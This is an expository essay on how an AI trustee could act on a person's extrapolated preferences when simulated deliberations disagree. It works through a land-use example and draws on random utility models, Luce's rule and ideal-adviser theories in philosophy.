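# When simulated deliberations of the same person disagree: treating extrapolated preferences as stochastic

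## What it means for one person's extrapolated preferences to vary

An extrapolated preference is what a person would want after some specified ideal reflection, such as thinking longer with more knowledge. One view is that a very capable AI acting on someone's behalf should follow that person's extrapolated preferences, which may differ from what the person asks for. Nobody ever completes an ideal reflection, so the AI has to estimate where it would lead. One way to do that is to simulate the person deliberating and see what they decide. If the AI repeats the simulation many times, the decisions may differ. The person then has a range of extrapolated preferences, some more common than others, and it is no longer obvious what it would mean to act on "the" extrapolated preference.

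The AI version of the idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay for the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky mainly wanted to find a goal for an AI acting for all of humankind, but he starts with one man, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the person helping him knows the diamond is in box B. If the helper hands over box A, Fred gets the box he asked for, but it is empty. He will be disappointed and will predictably wish he had picked box B, which he would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred asks for his decision and what he would have asked for with that knowledge his volition, and he wants a powerful AI to follow the volition.

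Missing facts are the simplest case. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on an AI reference site, lists three directions for extrapolating a person, which are more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge and self-control. Someone set on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop after seeing how much they are motivated by bitterness toward the people who wear them. Yudkowsky's own list also includes growing up further in the company of other people, since he did not want to extrapolate people as if they made all their decisions alone.

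What people ask for can differ from what they want, and this matters in practice now that they hand tasks to AI agents. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. In their experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. On 13 new pairs, an agent working from the instructions matched people's own choices 71% of the time, and an agent that saw only their earlier choices matched 74%. An agent needed only two earlier choices to do as well as one with the instructions.

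That is a small difference, and both agents were trying to predict what people choose as they are. Yudkowsky's argument goes further. An agent that treated Fred's choice of box A like any other choice would learn to give him the empty box.

Fred's boxes hardly call for a simulation, since anyone can see what he would pick if he knew. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would first need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. For cases like this, Yudkowsky describes the ideal that the AI approximates as upgrading the person's mind, whether by inserting knowledge, having the person think for a year, or seeing what opinion the person holds after fifty more years of growing up.

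A run is one simulated deliberation of this kind, from the person's starting point to a conclusion. Its verdict is the option chosen at the end. The simulated person also ends with a view of the options that lost, so a run gives every option a score. These scores make up the run's evaluation, and the verdict is the option with the highest score. The specification has to include the length of the reflection, because a person can change their mind again later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about regret. It proposes to judge an AI's influence on a person from the standpoint of the preferences the person ends up with, and the judgment is explicitly relative to the date when one asks.

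Yudkowsky expected extrapolations of the same person to differ. He remarks that different "Everett branches" of Fred (versions of Fred in parallel histories where chance quantum events turned out differently) would probably write different AIs. In his words, the AI extrapolates "a spread-out range of possibilities, not the answer."

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky defines three quantities to describe an extrapolated volition. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them with something more elegant, but people still use his terms.

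Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where the extrapolated volition is unpredictable, intractable or random. For example, if you would predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, there is no spread. There is spread if you have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on things that are random at the quantum level, settled but unknown, or too hard to compute. About 30 in 100 runs would then end with you wanting the banana. Yudkowsky gives no formula for the amount of spread, but a simple measure is the chance that two runs end in different verdicts. This is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, for the banana, and zero when every run agrees.

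Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it, but would complain indignantly that you wanted one if you didn't. Every run might show this same contradiction, so there can be muddle without spread. Fred is muddled about the diamond if he refuses to consider that it might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant on finding box A empty. A closely related case is the diner in Arbital who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions.

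Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Distance is zero at the person's actual decision. At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, the person would agree only after extended education and argument, and the conclusion would seem obvious in hindsight. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve purely out of hatred but believes he is protecting others. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan. At long distance, the present person would find the volition incomprehensible.

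Yudkowsky thinks spread can shrink with distance as well as grow, even though a longer deliberation leaves more room for things to go differently. Someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may carry that uncertainty into hundreds or millions of other decisions. But someone now torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

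### Maya's land

Suppose Maya leaves a piece of land to an AI trustee, with instructions to do whatever she would have wanted if she had thought it through. The trustee can keep the land wild (A), build homes on it (B), or do some of each (C). It has her letters and a record of many of her past choices, and it simulates her deliberation 100 times, each time starting from Maya as she was when she signed the will and giving her the same simulated year. Each run ends with a score from 0 to 10 for every option. Assume also that the scores mean the same thing in every run, so a 7 in one is as strong as a 7 in another. This is a large assumption, but without it the trustee could not add up scores from different runs.

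| Number of runs | A: keep it wild | B: build homes | C: some of each | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 0 | 6 | A |
| 35 | 0 | 10 | 7 | B |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 | C |

If each verdict's share of the runs is its probability, two runs disagree 63.5% of the time. Each simulated Maya has a clear ranking and no complaint about it, so the disagreement shows no sign of confusion. The evaluations also contain information that the verdicts omit. C is the least common verdict, but it never scores below 6, while A scores zero in 55 runs and B in 45.

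### Why the runs differ

The same table could come about in three quite different ways.

One source of variation is chance within the deliberation. Even an exact copy of Maya might deliberate differently on two occasions because a memory happens to surface on only one of them. Yudkowsky holds that quantum events make a perfect simulation of a person impossible with any amount of computing power, and that a definite answer may therefore not exist even in principle. A simulator also adds randomness unrelated to Maya, such as the random draws its program makes.

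Another source of variation is the trustee's ignorance of Maya. Suppose it cannot tell from the letters whether she loved the woods for the wildlife or only for the quiet. It has to guess, and if it guesses differently in different runs, its verdicts will vary even if the real Maya would have reached the same conclusion every time. Better information about her would reduce this part of the variation.

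On one theory, the variation reflects only our ignorance of a fixed answer. A page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, identifies what is right for a person at a given moment with a fixed "logical constant," the output of the extrapolation, about which everyone can only be uncertain. The 45, 35 and 20 would then be odds on what that single answer is. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

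Simulations of real people give some idea of how these two sources compare. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. Given only a person's demographic details, the model matched 60.4% of that person's answers on a long-running social survey. With the interview and the person's other survey answers, it matched 72.8%, so some of the error came from missing information about the person. When the people themselves answered again two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their earlier answers. The answers they didn't repeat reflect a mix of real wavering, carelessness and changes of mind.

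When Park and colleagues ran their simulations a second time, the simulations gave almost the same answers, whereas the people they imitated changed about one answer in five. A hundred runs of such a simulator would have shown hardly any of that variation. These were quick survey answers, and answers reached after a year of reflection might vary differently, but the result is a reason not to treat the spread across runs as a direct measure of how much the person varies. A simulator could presumably also vary more than the person it imitates.

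The remaining source is path dependence, where the result of a deliberation depends on the order or accidents of what the person considered. In one run, Maya reads a neighbor's letter about rising rents and then walks through the woods. In another, she takes the walk first, decides she is someone who protects wild places, and reads the letter as a plea to be resisted. By the end of the year both Mayas have seen everything, and they still disagree. This could happen even if the process involved no chance and the trustee knew Maya completely. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the programmers of such an AI. He suggests that different starting definitions of volition might lead to the same endpoint or to several, each satisfactory by its own standard, and that something as slight as a bird chirping at the programmers' window might make the difference.

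Chance and path dependence are easy to confuse because they often work together. Chance may determine whether the letter or the walk comes first, and path dependence makes that order affect the outcome. If a deliberation always corrected for the order of its steps, an early accident would have no lasting effect.

The trustee can partly separate the sources of disagreement by experiment. It can learn more about Maya and see whether the runs agree more. It can also present the same considerations in the same order in every run, then change the order and compare the results. If the runs still disagree when the order is fixed and there is nothing left to learn about her, the disagreement comes from chance, either in Maya or in the simulator.

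### Five ways to act on the runs

Suppose the trustee has done what it can along these lines and the table still applies. There are five main views about what it should do with the land.

If reflection has one answer, disagreement between runs means that the deliberation is unfinished or the simulation is faulty, and the trustee should keep improving both until the runs agree.

Under the mode rule, the trustee acts on the verdict that more runs reach than any other, which is A, with 45.

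Under the sampling rule, the system picks one run at random and acts on that run's verdict, so A has a 45% chance of being chosen, B 35% and C 20%.

Under the averaging rule, it averages the evaluations and picks the option with the highest average, which is C:

- A: (45 × 10 + 35 × 0 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 4.5
- B: (45 × 0 + 35 × 10 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 4.5
- C: (45 × 6 + 35 × 7 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 7.15

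On the view that the matter should stay open, the trustee treats none of the three options as what Maya wanted and tries to keep all three possible, which for now means not building.

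## How random utility models and Luce's rule describe choices that vary

All five views accept that 45 of Maya's runs chose A, 35 chose B and 20 chose C, but they disagree about what we can infer about her from this. Psychologists and economists ran into a similar problem long before anyone proposed simulating a deliberation, because real people who face the same choice twice often choose differently. Their mathematics lets us work out what choice frequencies imply about a person, and several of the results are negative.

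### Thurstone's fluctuating judge

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. A judge who compares the same two specimens many times will not always pick the better one if the difference is small. Thurstone supposed that each specimen sets off a reaction in the judge, that the strength of the reaction fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and that the judge picks whichever specimen produces the stronger reaction at that moment. He left open whether the reaction was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical.

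He spaced his scale so that the reactions to any one specimen form a bell curve. The center of the curve is the specimen's scale value, S, and its standard deviation is σ. For two specimens, his law is:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ converts the share of occasions on which the judge prefers the first specimen into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The correlation r measures how strongly the two reactions vary together. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both specimens than usual, which makes r positive. If one specimen looks worse because the other looks unusually good, r is negative. Thurstone's simplest version sets r to zero and gives every specimen the same σ, which becomes the unit of measurement. In this version, a judge who prefers the first specimen 84% of the time places it about 1.4 units above the second.

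Thurstone had to make some assumption about the correlation r. If every pair of specimens had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observed frequencies. Even with one correlation for all pairs, the equations can't be solved unless the judge compares at least five specimens.

Thurstone meant the law mainly for one person who judges repeatedly, and he needed a further assumption to apply it to a group. That makes it closer to the trustee's problem than much of the later work on choice, where the variation is between people. He also pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that without an outside standard of correctness, the frequencies are only proportions of similar judgments. Similarly, 45 of Maya's runs agree with one another, but showing that they are right takes a further argument.

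### The random utility model

Economists later dropped the bell curve and kept the rest. In a random utility model, every option has a utility on each occasion, the utilities vary from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option whose utility is highest at the time. If U(x) is the utility of x, then:

P(x from S) = the probability that U(x) > U(y) for every other option y in the set S

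Random utility models usually assume that exact ties have zero probability. Only the order of the utilities affects the choice, so the utilities can be replaced with a probability for each possible ranking. *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, an early mathematical treatment by Block and Marschak (1959), reflects this in its title. Applied to one person, the model supposes that the person has a set of rankings and makes each decision using one drawn at random. Braga describes the theory of the economists Loomes and Sugden this way in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*

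Maya's evaluations fit this description with three rankings. The order is A, C, B in 45% of runs; B, C, A in 35%; and C, B, A in 20%. This is enough to work out how often the runs would choose each remaining plan if one became impossible, as long as losing a plan doesn't change how a run ranks the others.

| Plans available | A: keep it wild | B: build homes | C: some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 45% | 35% | 20% |
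| A and B | 45% | 55% | |
| A and C | 45% | | 55% |
| B and C | | 35% | 65% |

A leads when all three plans are available but loses to each of the others in a head-to-head comparison. If the county forbids splitting the land, the 20 runs that chose C all switch to B, because in those runs B scores 5 and A scores 0.

### Luce's rule

The psychologist Duncan Luce took a different approach in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. He made no guess about what happens in the person's head and instead imposed a condition on the frequencies themselves. For any option x in a set S, and any larger set T that contains S, he required that:

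P(x from T) = P(S from T) × P(x from S)

P(S from T) is the probability that the person's choice from T is in S. Under the condition, the person is as likely to choose x directly from a long list as to choose the short list containing x and then choose x from that short list.

A formula follows almost at once if no probability is exactly zero or one. Let T be the full set of options and call P(x from T) the weight of x, or w(x). The probability of choosing something in S is then the sum of the weights in S. Dividing both sides of the condition by that sum gives Luce's rule:

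P(x from S) = w(x) / (sum of w(y) over every y in S)

Any positive weights give choice probabilities that satisfy Luce's condition, and multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves those probabilities unchanged. The odds of choosing x over y are w(x) to w(y) whatever else is on the list, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Rodríguez comments in lecture notes on statistical models that whether this property is reasonable depends very much on the choices in question.

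Maya's weights would be 45, 35 and 20. These fit her verdicts perfectly when all three plans are available, but weights can be found to fit any frequencies from a single list of options. With C removed, Luce's rule gives A a 45/80 chance against B, or 56%, although A beats B in only 45% of her runs. The rule is wrong here because it divides the runs that chose C between A and B in proportion to their weights, even though every one of those runs ranks B above A.

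### From noisy utilities to Luce's rule

Thurstone's theory of a mental process is closely related to Luce's rule about behavior. Yellott (1977) explains the connection in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. Each option has a fixed utility u(x), and on each occasion a random amount is added to it, independently for each option. If the random amounts follow what is now usually called a Gumbel distribution, the choices follow Luce's rule exactly. A Gumbel distribution looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, and a Gumbel variable falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)).

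The proof is short. Write w(x) for e^u(x), the exponential of the fixed utility. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of a random waiting time Y, of the kind that describes radioactive decay, with an average of 1. The noisy utility of x is therefore u(x) − ln Y, which equals −ln(Y/w(x)), and it is highest for the option with the smallest Y/w(x). So one can picture each option as having an alarm clock that rings at random, at an average rate of w(x), and a person who takes whichever option rings first. If W is the sum of all the weights, the chance density that x rings at time t while the other clocks are still silent is:

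w(x) × e^(−W × t)

Adding this up over all times t from zero onward gives w(x)/W, which is Luce's rule.

Economists call this the logit model. If C's utility is set at 0, Maya's verdicts correspond to utilities of 0.81 for A and 0.56 for B. Yellott proved that among models with independent noise from the same distribution for every option, only those with Gumbel noise agree with Luce's rule on choices from both pairs and triples. On pairs alone, some other distributions also agree with the rule, and a table Luce published shows that Thurstone's normal distribution gives almost identical predictions.

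With only two options, Luce's rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(x over y) = w(x) / (w(x) + w(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

A person picks each of two options with equal utility 50% of the time. If one option's utility is higher by 1, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The odds multiply along a chain, so someone who favors x over y by 2 to 1 and y over z by 3 to 1 must favor x over z by 6 to 1. AI developers use the same formula to learn from people's comparisons of pairs of answers.

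### A second wild-land plan

The best-known objection to Luce's rule comes from the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Blavatskyy (2023) gives the famous version, in which a traveler can go by car or by blue bus, and then a red bus is added that is the same as the blue one in every way that matters. The red bus should take half of the blue bus's riders and none of the drivers. But if car and bus were equally likely at first, Luce's rule gives each of the three vehicles a third, so the share of car trips falls from a half to a third. Debreu's own example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony.

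Now suppose a surveyor gives the trustee a second plan for keeping Maya's land wild, A*, which differs from A only in moving a footpath to the other bank of the stream. Maya doesn't care where the footpath goes. Luce's rule gives A* the same weight as A, so the wild-land plans together have 90 out of a total weight of 145, or 62%. Under her three kinds of evaluation, however, the wild-land plans together stay at 45%, because the 45 runs that ranked A first now rank A and A* joint first and split between them, while the other 55 runs don't change.

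| | Before A* | After A*, by Luce's rule | After A*, by Maya's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-land plans together | 45% | 62% | 45% |
| B: build homes | 35% | 24% | 35% |
| C: some of each | 20% | 14% | 20% |

If the list included ten versions of the wild-land plan, Luce's rule would give them a combined probability of 89%. Whoever drew up the list could therefore get nearly any result by changing how many versions of each plan it included.

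The independent noise causes the trouble. Under the logit model, A and A* each get their own random boost, so the wild-land idea has two chances at a high one. In Maya's runs, whatever raises the value of A raises the value of A* just as much. Thurstone's correlation r can represent this, but Yellott shows that once the noise can be correlated, nobody can work out its distribution from choices alone. Yellott also shows that Luce's rule handles copies well when every option has the same number of them. If a waiter brings five identical cups each of coffee, tea and milk instead of one, the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same, and under Luce's rule it does. The rule fails when some options have more copies than others.

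This is a problem for the trustee only if it uses Luce's rule to predict. Running the simulation again with A* on the list would presumably give 45%, while fitting the rule to the old verdicts and extending it to the new list would give 62%. The trustee may be tempted to rely on the rule when runs take a lot of compute.

### What the frequencies have to satisfy

The general random utility model avoids the red-bus problem because it allows any set of rankings with any probabilities. It can therefore fit any choice frequencies from a single list of options. For example, it fits a 45% frequency for A if the rankings with A at the top have a total probability of 45%. But frequencies from several overlapping lists can contradict it.

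The simplest condition is regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one already on the list. If A is the best of three plans in some run, it is still the best after one of the others is removed, so removing a plan can't lower A's share. Real people sometimes violate regularity. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, mention experiments in which people chose an option more often after the experimenter added another that was plainly worse than that option but not plainly worse than its rival.

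With three options, regularity is all that the model requires. With four or more there are further conditions. For instance, the share that A loses when C joins the list can't be larger when D is already there:

P(A from A, B) − P(A from A, B, C) ≥ P(A from A, B, D) − P(A from A, B, C, D)

Adding C to the list changes the choice from A to C in the runs where A ranks above every other option already on the list and C ranks above A. If D is also on the list, A must rank above D too, so the number of these runs can fall or stay the same but can't rise.

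Block and Marschak found the general pattern. For an option x and a set S that includes it, their calculation starts with P(x from S), subtracts P(x from T) for every set T that adds one option to S, adds it for every set that adds two, and keeps alternating up to the full list. If the choices come from random rankings, the result is the probability that x ranks above everything else in S and below everything outside S, so it can't be negative. For B in the set {A, B}, Maya's frequencies give 55% − 35% = 20%, which is the share of runs with the ranking C, B, A.

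*Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits Block and Marschak with showing that every random utility model satisfies these inequalities, and Jean-Claude Falmagne with proving the converse in 1978, that if all the inequalities hold, some set of rankings with suitable probabilities produces the frequencies. Falmagne's test needs the frequencies from every possible list. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) explains that McFadden and Richter later gave a test that works with incomplete data, though it generally involves infinitely many inequalities.

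A trustee that only derives choices from complete evaluations will pass Falmagne's test automatically, because it has assumed that each run has one ranking for all lists. The test is informative if the trustee runs new deliberations for different lists, because a simulated Maya might react to the list itself, as real people do.

Passing does not reveal which rankings the person has. Add a plan D, to sell the land and give away the money, and compare two ways in which Maya's deliberations might turn out:

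- Half of the runs rank the plans A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C.
- Half of the runs rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D.

Both cases produce the same choice frequencies for every list of plans. A and B split evenly when both are on the list, either one always wins when the other is absent, and C and D split evenly when they are the only plans left. Yet the runs that favor wild land prefer C to D in one case and D to C in the other. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) attributes the general result to the economist Peter Fishburn and lists special assumptions that restore a unique answer, such as requiring each utility to follow the standard theory of choice under risk. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) explains that the problem arises because the data give the frequencies for each list but don't record which choices from different lists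 go together. Economists seldom have that record, but the trustee does because it can look at how the same run ranks all four plans.

### Four explanations for variable choices

A random utility model describes choices as if the person always picked the option with the highest utility, but it doesn't specify what that utility is. At least four different accounts of a person could explain a spread like Maya's.

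One kind of model adds random error to a fixed utility. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, write it as a person choosing x over y when u(x) − u(y) + ε is greater than zero, where u never changes and ε is random. Choosing the worse option is a mistake, and mistakes are more common when the two utilities are close. On one interpretation, the error comes from noise in the brain as it computes what the options are worth. In a cruder version, the person works out the best option correctly but sometimes chooses another by accident. Permana (2019), in *Why do people prefer randomisation?*, calls this a tremble, and in its simplest form each wrong option is equally likely. If Maya really wanted A and picked it 45% of the time, a simple tremble would make her pick B and C 27.5% of the time each. It can't produce her actual 35% and 20%, though a tremble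 that made B more likely than C could.

The utilities themselves might instead change. In this account, Maya cares most about wildlife on some days and about her neighbors' rents on others. Each choice correctly expresses what she wants that day, but she has no single preference behind all her choices.

A third possibility is that people vary their choices on purpose. The economist Mark Machina suggested in 1985 that someone might prefer a mixture of two options to either one alone. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues developed this idea into a full model, in which a person picks the best of all lotteries over the available options. Suppose Maya judges a lottery by multiplying its average score for wildlife by its average score for housing, using different scores from those in her table. Keeping the land wild scores 9 for wildlife and 1 for housing, and building homes scores 1 for wildlife and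 9 for housing. Either plan alone comes to 9, but a coin toss between them averages 5 on each score and comes to 25, so she prefers the coin toss.

This kind of randomizing breaks regularity. Suppose C scores 4.9 on both counts, for a product of 24. When all three plans are available, the coin toss between A and B is still best, so she picks A half the time and never picks C. If B becomes impossible, A is no longer much use to her, and under the best remaining lottery she picks C about 97% of the time. Removing B cuts A's share from 50% to about 3%. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that their model must break regularity somewhere unless the person randomizes only to break ties. Choice frequencies from several lists can therefore distinguish it from any random utility model.

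Other models of deliberate randomization satisfy regularity, though. In one by Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), the person chooses probabilities that maximize expected utility minus a penalty, which gives them a reason to spread their choices. If the penalty for choosing x with probability p is p × ln p, the best probabilities are proportional to e^u(x), as in Luce's rule.

Finally, Maya may have an incomplete preference, where she neither prefers one plan to another nor counts them as equally good. A common model of this is that she has several standards and prefers x to y only when every standard ranks x higher. If her three kinds of evaluation are the standards, they don't agree about any pair of plans. Each run still has to end in a verdict, which may depend on which standard came to mind first. Then the 45% for A measures how often a standard that favors A came first, and is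 little evidence of how good A is. If A and B were instead exactly tied for her, adding one acre of woods to A would be enough to make it better, but with an incomplete preference the extra acre may not help.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues doubt that incomplete preferences alone can explain the choices they observed. People's choices vary more when two options are close in value, and a theory of incomplete preference needs a further assumption to explain that.

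### The same frequencies from error and from change

Choice frequencies can't separate mistakes from real changes in what a person wants, which is simple to check by hand.

Take a version of Maya whose verdicts split 45, 35 and 20 as before, but who also follows Luce's rule when a plan is missing. She picks A over B 56% of the time, A over C 69% and B over C 64%. On one account, her utilities are always 0.81 for A, 0.56 for B and 0 for C, and Gumbel noise disturbs her choices. On the other, she makes no mistakes, and her ranking really changes from one occasion to the next with these probabilities:

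| Ranking | Share of occasions |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 28.6% |
| A, C, B | 16.4% |
| B, A, C | 24.2% |
| B, C, A | 10.8% |
| C, A, B | 11.2% |
| C, B, A | 8.8% |

Adding up the rows where A comes before B gives 56%, and the other frequencies also match. On the first account, Maya always wants the land wild but chooses something else by mistake in 55% of runs, while on the second she wants homes about a third of the time. The result about costs allows a third interpretation, in which she makes no mistakes, never changes her mind, and varies her choices deliberately.

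More data of the same kind would not show whether Maya has a fixed utility with error or a utility that changes. Given any fixed utility u and error ε, we can define U as u + ε and call it her real utility at the moment. Both descriptions then give the same choice on every occasion and from every list. Conversely, given any changing utility U, we can pick any fixed u and call the difference error. We could even say that Maya always wants C and that her errors happen to run against it. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, since a simulator might find it easier to write a moving case for an extreme than for a compromise.

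To rule such stories out, one has to assume something about the errors. If they are independent and have the same distribution for every option, the option with the highest utility is also the most frequent verdict, and Maya wants A. But the evaluations in her original table contradict that assumption, because A is the most frequent verdict among three plans but loses to B when only those two are compared, which such errors can't produce. One might instead assume that the errors in her 0-to-10 scores average out to zero. Then her fixed utilities are close to the averages that the averaging rule uses, and she wants C. Both theories treat her verdicts as a fixed preference plus errors, but they lead to different plans.

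Caliari and Petri (2024) show in *Irrational Random Utility Models* that choice frequencies can fit a random utility model even if nobody making the choices has a ranking. In their example, half of a group of diners prefer chicken to steak, half prefer steak to chicken, and everyone puts frogs' legs last. The same frequencies would result if half the diners switched from chicken to steak whenever frogs' legs were also on the menu and the other half switched from steak to chicken, though no ranking fits either pattern.

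The coincidence in that example is fragile, because if the preferences split 51 to 49, at least 2% of the diners must have a consistent ranking. But Caliari and Petri also show that whenever every ranking has positive probability, as in the logit model, some fraction of the choosers could be inconsistent without changing the frequencies. Their results concern groups, but the same arithmetic applies if occasions in one person's life replace the diners. Caliari and Petri conclude that judgments about what is good for people are uncertain without separate evidence that each chooser is consistent.

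The trustee can get some of that evidence by asking the same run to choose from several lists, since an inconsistent run would switch between chicken and steak. This test does not help separate error from change, because both accounts imply the same choices for every run. To separate them in real people, experimenters have had to look beyond choice frequencies, for example by asking people whether they varied their answers on purpose.

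## The view that reflection has one answer and disagreement shows it is unfinished

The trustee can't tell from the frequencies of Maya's verdicts which of her runs went wrong, or whether any did. That requires a separate standard, and one view supplies it by assuming that there is a single answer to what Maya would want after ideal reflection. If so, at least 55 of the 100 runs missed it, since no verdict came up in more than 45. On this view, the trustee should look for the mistakes, as an accountant would after adding up the same column three times and getting three totals, rather than conclude that the column has a range of sums.

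### Ideal advisers

Philosophers have long used imaginary advisers to explain how someone's values could be mistaken even if values depend on attitudes. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes a well-known version that Roderick Firth published in 1952. For Firth, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Among other things, the observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. Because the definition refers to any ideal observer, neither reaction would count as correct if two ideal observers could react to the same act in opposite ways.

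Richard Brandt used the ideal observer mainly as a standard of correctness, and less as an account of what moral words mean. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, reprints Brandt's list of the theory's merits, one of which is that it explains why people give up an opinion when they see that it rested on self-interest or missing information.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what is good for a particular person, A, and makes the adviser an improved version of A. This adviser, A+, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ had to step into A's position. He sets aside what A+ wants for itself because the two have different needs. For instance, A+ has no use for more information, but A might.

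In Railton's example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

According to Railton, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and situation, and Lonnie-Plus's opinion only reflects those facts. He compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might give a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The chance is one in five because of the physical facts, which also explain the physicist's opinion, and not because the physicist holds that opinion.

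This is probably the best argument for a fixed target, because it lets us treat each of Maya's runs as a measurement. If three thermometers show different temperatures in the same bath, at least two of them are wrong. Railton describes how such errors could arise. Giving people the knowledge and powers they would need to judge their own interests may change their psychology, and so change the interests we wanted to measure. He thinks this calls for caution and a theory of this effect, but is not enough reason to doubt that the interests exist.

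Railton allows that A+ might find several options equally good for A. That wouldn't explain Maya's table, since her runs don't contain ties. Forty-five of them give option A a 10 and option B a 0.

He also asks whether the description of A+ settles what A+ would want, and he gives two reasons for hope. First, we are often fairly sure what someone would want after a small change in belief, as with Lonnie and the milk, and a large change can be made up of many small ones. We could then follow the steps to A+ if their order makes no difference in the end, which Railton calls "a big 'if'." Second, as people come to share more beliefs, they tend to share more desires, so complete information may fix most of what A+ wants.

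### Values that are there to discover

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor discusses what happens if that hope fails. Your idealized values are what you would value if you were perfectly wise and informed. They might be there for you to discover, in which case open-minded reflection could not lead you to vastly different conclusions in different runs. Or they might be under-defined, so that even someone who knew everything about you could not find one set of values that is uniquely yours. Gloor treats the difference as a matter of degree.

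Gloor lists reaching confident but very different conclusions across runs as one way of having under-defined values. He also writes that if the runs differ, this suggests "something unreliable about the way we do reflection." This could be true whether or not reflection has one answer, though it sounds like support for the view that it does. A procedure can be unreliable because it keeps missing an answer that exists or, in a looser sense, because accidents determine where it ends and there was never an answer to miss. Repairing the procedure would lead to the answer only in the first case.

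Gloor thinks the truth is somewhere in between, partly because setting up a reflection takes so many judgment calls. Someone who spends years thinking alone may get lonely, but any companions will influence the outcome. The way an AI assistant words its explanations may also sway the person. If the outside world is on pause, with nobody in urgent need of help, the person may be less inclined to devote their life to a cause. Two simulated Mayas could settle these matters differently and reach different values without either having made an obvious mistake.

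One could still argue that the trustee should act as if there were one answer, because further reflection may find it if it exists and does little harm if it doesn't. Gloor examines a similar argument for betting on an objective morality and accepts it for people who have no firm convictions yet. But people who already have an ideal they want to live by could lose it in the process, which Gloor counts as a real loss. If Maya spent forty years protecting the woods, reopening the question for her risks that kind of loss.

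### Whether one adviser can appreciate every life

Another group of objections is about the adviser. David Sobel argued in 1994 that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In a 2012 LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author describe the arrangement Sobel thought most plausible, in which the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end.

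Sobel did not think this would work. Suddenly remembering a life may be quite unlike living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. An adviser who had known perfection might also conclude that the ordinary person is so limited that they would be better off dead. Since a person's outlook changes over time, each moment of their life would have a different adviser, with no obvious way to choose among them when they conflict.

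Connie Rosati argues, as summarized in a review by Norlin (1995), that someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to kill off. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice, by contrast, doesn't change your tastes. On her account, an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that no independent personality remained to prefer one of them.

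If Sobel and Rosati are right, a longer simulation won't necessarily make Maya's runs agree. If the trustee lets some simulated Mayas raise children in the new homes and others live alone in the woods, each might come to appreciate her own life in a way that keeps her from appreciating the other.

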